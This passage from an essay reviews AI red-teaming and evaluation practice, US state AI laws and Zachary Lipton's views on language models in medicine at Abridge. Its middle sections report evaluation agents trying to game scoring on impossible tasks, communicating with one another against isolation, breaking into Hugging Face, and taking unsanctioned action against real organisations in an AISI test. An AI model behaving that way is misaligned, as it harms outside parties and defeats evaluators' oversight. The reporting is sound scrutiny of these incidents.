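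This answers most of the paper's questions about planning and resources. Readers know which models AISI tested, in what condition and against what threat, what counted as success, and what each success cost. As for an attacker's resources, almost any criminal group could afford $168, but a real company might have staff watching the network.

OpenAI has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it has a partial answer. It rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out that the model had reached this level. But the rating covers only what a model can do, and whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how well the safeguards work. AISI switched off the safeguards for its test,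 so the results cannot show whether the public version is safe enough.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A precise test can still go badly wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, which gave each agent a particular software flaw to exploit and a piece of data to retrieve as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. This led to a break-in at Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

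Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the evaluator METR. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

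ExploitGym had a specific threat and a clear criterion for success, as Feffer and colleagues had asked, but the criterion contributed to the trouble because the agents were trying to satisfy the scoring system. Their question bank covers what access testers have to the model, but not whether the test could harm anyone outside the test. That omission was understandable in 2024, when most red teaming was about harmful text and images, but it is a serious gap for models that can act on other people's computers.

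AISI reported its Astra results carefully, but it had a similar problem containing a test. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, and it later tightened the security of its evaluations. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that better security controls alone would not prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

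OpenAI did much better on the paper's questions about reporting. It published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page independent account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, and they admitted relying heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the material. None of the six exercises in the 2024 paper had an outside investigation on this scale.

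But OpenAI had invited the investigators, chosen the dates they could examine and kept the right to remove non-public information. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident were outside their scope, so their report could not answer the question bank's items about fixes and who is responsible for them.

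### What the state laws add

New state laws make some of this compulsory, whereas under voluntary red teaming a company could decide whether to tell anyone what had gone wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks, and will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

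Illinois goes further with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, from 2028, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Outside scrutiny there will no longer depend on an invitation, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is harder to judge whether they were the right tests without the agreed standards that Feffer and colleagues wanted.

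## Lipton on language models and medicine, 2022–2026

While working on the red-teaming paper, Lipton also ran research and engineering at Abridge, whose product depends on language models, so he had to decide which jobs he would trust them to do. His interviews and testimony from these years, which start shortly before ChatGPT's release, give a fair idea of what he decided.

### Before ChatGPT

On 27 January 2022 Lipton reviewed the previous year's research on the TWIML podcast, in *AI Rewind 2021* (2022). The producers' description mentions a "recent slowdown in innovation in the field", but their wording is a poor guide to how strongly Lipton held that view. Others were saying similar things that winter. Three weeks earlier another TWIML guest, John Bohannon of Primer AI, had said that language research was back in an "incremental phase".

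If there was a slowdown, it ended quickly. In June a Google model got the MATH score that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters, and ChatGPT followed in November. Someone who counted only new ideas could still have called 2022 a slow year, because the Google model was a large language model with extra training on mathematical text. Lipton had judged GPT-2 by much the same standard.

In October 2022 Lipton, then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the Gradient Podcast a long interview titled "Where Machine Learning Falls Short". The topics included language models that learn from nonsense and faults in question-answering research, and he had run experiments on both. In 2018 he and Divyansh Kaushik tested reading comprehension programs by hiding either the question or the passage. On 14 of 20 tasks in one popular collection, programs that never saw the question got more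 than half the answers right.

The nonsense experiments were about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text before it learns a particular task. In 2021 Kundan Krishna, Jeffrey Bigham and Lipton pretrained models on documents made of random strings of characters, then taught them to summarise real articles. The models did nearly as well as ones pretrained on real text. For summarisation, at least, much of the benefit of pretraining seemed to come from something other than knowledge gained from the text, which was the usual explanation among researchers.

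This was good evidence about the models of the time, which researchers trained separately for each task. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which answers questions on thousands of subjects without separate training for each. People still argue about how much such systems understand, often using the phrase "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced it in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning. Salvaggio (2026) called it an "increasingly contested analogy" in October, after Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had both published updates. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least seven different claims that go under the label, so the phrase is a good example of what Lipton and Steinhardt called a suitcase word. Lipton's experiments support only one modest version, that a model can score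 well on a test without the understanding the test was meant to measure.

He was also about to commit much of his career to language models. In Super Data Science Podcast's *Generative AI for Medicine, with Prof. Zack Lipton* (2024), he said that he had advised Abridge and then become its chief scientist "about a year and a half ago". He had decided that "This is our moment to do this." He therefore probably made the decision around autumn 2022, close to ChatGPT's release and possibly before it, although Abridge did not announce his appointment until February 2023. He seems to have thought that machine learning had serious faults but was good enough to build a medical product on.

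### The Senate statement

On 8 November 2023 Lipton took part in a closed Senate forum on privacy and liability. His written statement, *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation* (2023), argues that AI policy should be specific to each use. He wrote that broad principles such as safety and trustworthiness had started a useful discussion, but that telling developers to follow them was like passing a law telling people to "be good". A medical chatbot and a hiring tool can hurt different people in different ways, so one set of requirements would be either too vague to guide anyone or wasteful for many of the businesses it covered.

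This works well for products with a single purpose, but less well for a general model, whose developer may not know what people will use it for. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested the OpenAI models for hacking ability, which they have whether a customer wants help with medical notes or with breaking into a network. A rule for hospitals would not address that ability. The state laws that followed in California and New York apply to the developers of the largest models, whatever the use, so legislators have partly rejected his advice. The statement does not discuss catastrophic risk.

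Lipton's most testable complaint was about President Biden's executive order, which defined the models it covered partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters. He called this "extremely brittle" and wrote that few researchers would be shocked if a technical development in the next year led to equally good models "with 1/10th as many parameters".

He was right, and the change came quickly. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the smallest model to score above 60% on the MMLU exams had 540 billion parameters in 2022. By 2024 a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion could do it, which is 142 times smaller and far below the order's threshold. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues estimated the general rate in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2025). They found that the performance developers could get from a given number of parameters had been doubling about every 3.5 months. Over a year that gives:

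2^(12 / 3.5) ≈ 11

So a year later, a model about one-eleventh the size could perform equally well, almost exactly the change Lipton had described. These figures come from benchmarks, which slightly overstate small models' abilities. Microsoft's model reasoned well for its size but stored fewer facts, as its developers acknowledged.

The order was less naive than Lipton made it sound, though. Its definition also required that a model be able to perform tasks that posed a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it could. Its interim reporting rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training, which California's SB 53 later adopted. A computing threshold is better than a parameter count at picking out the newest and strongest models, because their developers have continued to spend more on training. Its main weakness is that it can also go out of date, as developers keep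 finding ways to do more with less computing. Smaller models eventually reach abilities that once required computing above the threshold, but the law doesn't cover them.

### Explanations that disagree

The statement also warned against requiring "explainable AI". Lipton named three popular methods. LIME makes small changes to an input, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. If a hospital's software flags a patient as high risk, LIME might attribute the prediction to age while SHAP attributes it to blood pressure.

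Lipton wrote that these methods had "only a dubious relationship to their claimed purposes", usually contradicted one another, and had failed most tests of whether they helped people. There was good support for this. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race and got LIME and SHAP to attribute its decisions to harmless features. But Lipton was wrong to treat the three alike. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled networks' parameters in 2018, some methods kept producing almost the same picture, so their pictures revealed little about the network. Grad-CAM's picture changed, as it should have. A method can pass this test without being useful to a doctor, though, so Lipton's advice not to write such methods into law still seems right.

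### Who is responsible

Lipton argued that liability should depend on how much control the human keeps. When a medical chatbot talks directly to a patient, and its diagnosis and treatment plan take effect without any doctor seeing them, all liability must, he wrote, rest with the companies that develop and deploy it. When a chatbot only suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor, who decides what to do, Lipton thought the situation was hard to distinguish from a doctor using Google, which is seldom held responsible for malpractice.

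Lipton introduced the autonomous chatbot as a thought experiment, "however unrealistic", but a narrow kind of autonomous diagnosis was already legal. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Its maker accepted liability for its diagnoses, as Lipton's principle would require, though the system was not a chatbot and did not prescribe anything.

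Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a pilot with the company Doctronic. Its AI questions patients who need to renew a prescription and can approve the renewal without a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and leaves out riskier categories such as painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI. This still falls short of Lipton's scenario, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But a machine now makes a treatment decision that a pharmacy acts on, a little over two years after he called the full version unrealistic. The rule he drew from the example has become more useful, even though that judgment has held up poorly.

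The comparison with Google is weaker. A search engine returns pages for the doctor to judge, whereas a chatbot can write a fluent answer about a particular patient, which a busy doctor may accept. Lipton himself said on the Super Data Science Podcast that people tend to rely too much on technology once it works well. If so, a doctor who formally has the final say may have much less control in practice, and a liability rule based only on who signed would not account for this.

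### How an Abridge note is made

Abridge's software is an ambient AI scribe. A doctor opens the patient's appointment in an app, presses record and talks to the patient as usual. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and other programs work out who was speaking and when. Language models then sort the content and write it up under the headings doctors use, such as the history of the illness and the treatment plan. The draft goes into the patient's medical record, where the doctor corrects and signs it. Lipton said a good assistant taking notes in the room could get a draft "90, 95% of the way there", leaving the doctor to add whatever nobody had said aloud.

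Language models sometimes confabulate, stating something false or unsupported as if it were fact. A confabulated drug allergy could stay in someone's record for years. Abridge addresses this by linking the note to its evidence. A doctor who doubts a sentence can highlight it, jump to the relevant part of the transcript and play the recording from that moment. Lipton summed up the idea by saying that "nobody's worried that microphones hallucinate". He explained that an ordinary text search would often fail to find the right passage, because the patient may have said "heart attack" where the note has "myocardial infarction".

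But the transcript can be wrong even when the microphone works perfectly. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. So the link to the audio is much more valuable than the link to the transcript.

Neither link helps much with omissions, since a doctor can't click on a sentence that isn't there. The links also help only if doctors use them, which they may do less often as the notes get better.

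Lipton also described how Abridge tests a new version of its software. Clinicians compare its notes with those of the old version without knowing which is which, and the company keeps counting their preferences until one version is clearly ahead. If the usual 5% significance test is run twenty times as the votes come in, the chance of declaring a winner when the versions are equally good rises to about 25%, so Abridge demands stronger evidence. It then releases the new version to a small group of experienced users before everyone else. "Troubling Trends" had asked researchers for this kind of care, though the account of the testing is the company's own. The test also compares Abridge notes only with each other, so it can't show whether doctors are better off with the product than without it.

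### Two randomised trials

Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested that directly in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (2025). They gave Abridge to 66 doctors and other clinicians over 24 weeks, randomly assigning who got it early and who had to wait. This let them compare clinicians who had the software with those still waiting for it.

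Scores for exhaustion and disengagement from work fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.62. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians also spent about half an hour less a day on documentation. They used the software for about 38% of their notes.

This is good evidence for Abridge's central claim that it relieves burnout. The main weakness is that clinicians knew when they had the software and rated their own exhaustion, so some of the improvement may reflect their expectations. The time saving is also modest compared with the problem Lipton described, two hours of clerical work for every hour with patients. A doctor who spends four hours a day on clerical work would save an eighth of that time if the software saved half an hour.

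A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, found smaller benefits. Paul Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX or Nabla, or to work as usual. Over two months, Nabla cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. They reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety incident.

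The UCLA result does not show how Abridge would have performed there, but it is a reason not to assume that all scribes are equally useful. It also supports Lipton's insistence that a doctor check the draft, because the drafts contained mistakes that somebody had to catch.

### What ChatGPT changed

In 2019 Lipton wrote that OpenAI had nothing other strong laboratories lacked. In March 2024 he called the company a "great pioneer" for the way it trained ChatGPT on people's preferences, and wondered who else had built a system that learned so effectively from feedback and affected so many people. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so a model trained this way can improve even when, as he put it, "nobody knows what perfect looks like". Clinical notes have the same difficulty, since doctors rarely have time to write perfect ones. A model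 that only imitated existing notes would learn the doctors' shortcuts.

General-purpose models also made it quicker to start work on a new feature. Lipton said that Abridge could use one to produce a rough version before it had any data, show it to doctors to find out what they wanted, and then train a specialised model on their corrections. He would replace an outside model with Abridge's own only when Abridge's was better.

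Despite his enthusiasm, he warned in Amplify Partners' *How Abridge Uses AI to Help Doctors Spend More Time With Patients* (2025) that a start-up could not simply use a speech model like Whisper in a hospital, because it would transcribe the diabetes drug Ozempic as "Olympic". The year before, he had said that outside systems recognised only about 4% of medical terms that were newer than their training data. He also told Amplify Partners that generated text remained hard to grade, since a note can differ from the reference answer and still be correct.

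Lipton was most cautious about using AI to make medical decisions. When the host of the 2024 podcast suggested that doctors might be unnecessary for many recommendations in a few decades, he said that he was a fan of science fiction but did not aspire to take doctors out of the loop. He considered drafts and suggestions "a much safer place to be operating in" than taking over judgment. He still hoped to help doctors make better decisions, for instance by showing them treatments that other specialists might have recommended. That would bring Abridge closer to the diagnostic assistant in his Senate statement. In October 2025, Abridge announced his appearance on the OpenAI podcast and quoted him on supporting doctors "for the entirety of their visits" (*OpenAI Podcast*, 2025).

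### Commercial interest

Lipton wrote the Senate statement in a personal capacity and named his job at Abridge in the first paragraph. The next day the company posted it on its website as *My Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), above an invitation to learn "how Abridge can help". Much of his advice also suited the company. Abridge leaves the final decision to a doctor, so under his liability principle it would carry less responsibility than the maker of an autonomous system. Because Abridge records patients, it also stood to benefit from his advice on privacy. He told senators that most of the privacy problems in his business were familiar, and that the new ones did not call for a broad rethinking of the rules on collecting data.

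His other views are harder to explain this way. He published his criticism of explanation methods in 2016, two years before Abridge was founded. The case against parameter counts proved correct, whatever his motives. His view that autonomous systems should carry all the liability could also become expensive for Abridge if it moved from drafting notes to making decisions.

But Lipton's academic and business careers overlapped. He said that Abridge's founder, the cardiologist Shiv Rao, approached him around the time the company began, and that he advised it before joining. "Troubling Trends" and the GPT-2 post therefore date from about the same time as his early involvement with Abridge, and the red-teaming paper came out when he was an executive there. By the time of Building With AI's *How Abridge Scaled to a $5.3B Valuation*, the company had raised another $300 million and he was being introduced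 as a co-founder.

Lipton's caution also helps Abridge's business. He said on the 2024 podcast that hospitals trusted the company partly because they knew its staff were not "like children running around with knives". A company selling to hospitals has a strong incentive to say that doctors will stay in charge, so his saying it is weak evidence of what he expects AI to be able to do. His 2018 and 2019 critiques are better evidence of his independent judgment, because he had less to gain from them. The Wisconsin trial is better evidence about Abridge than anything he says as its chief scientist.
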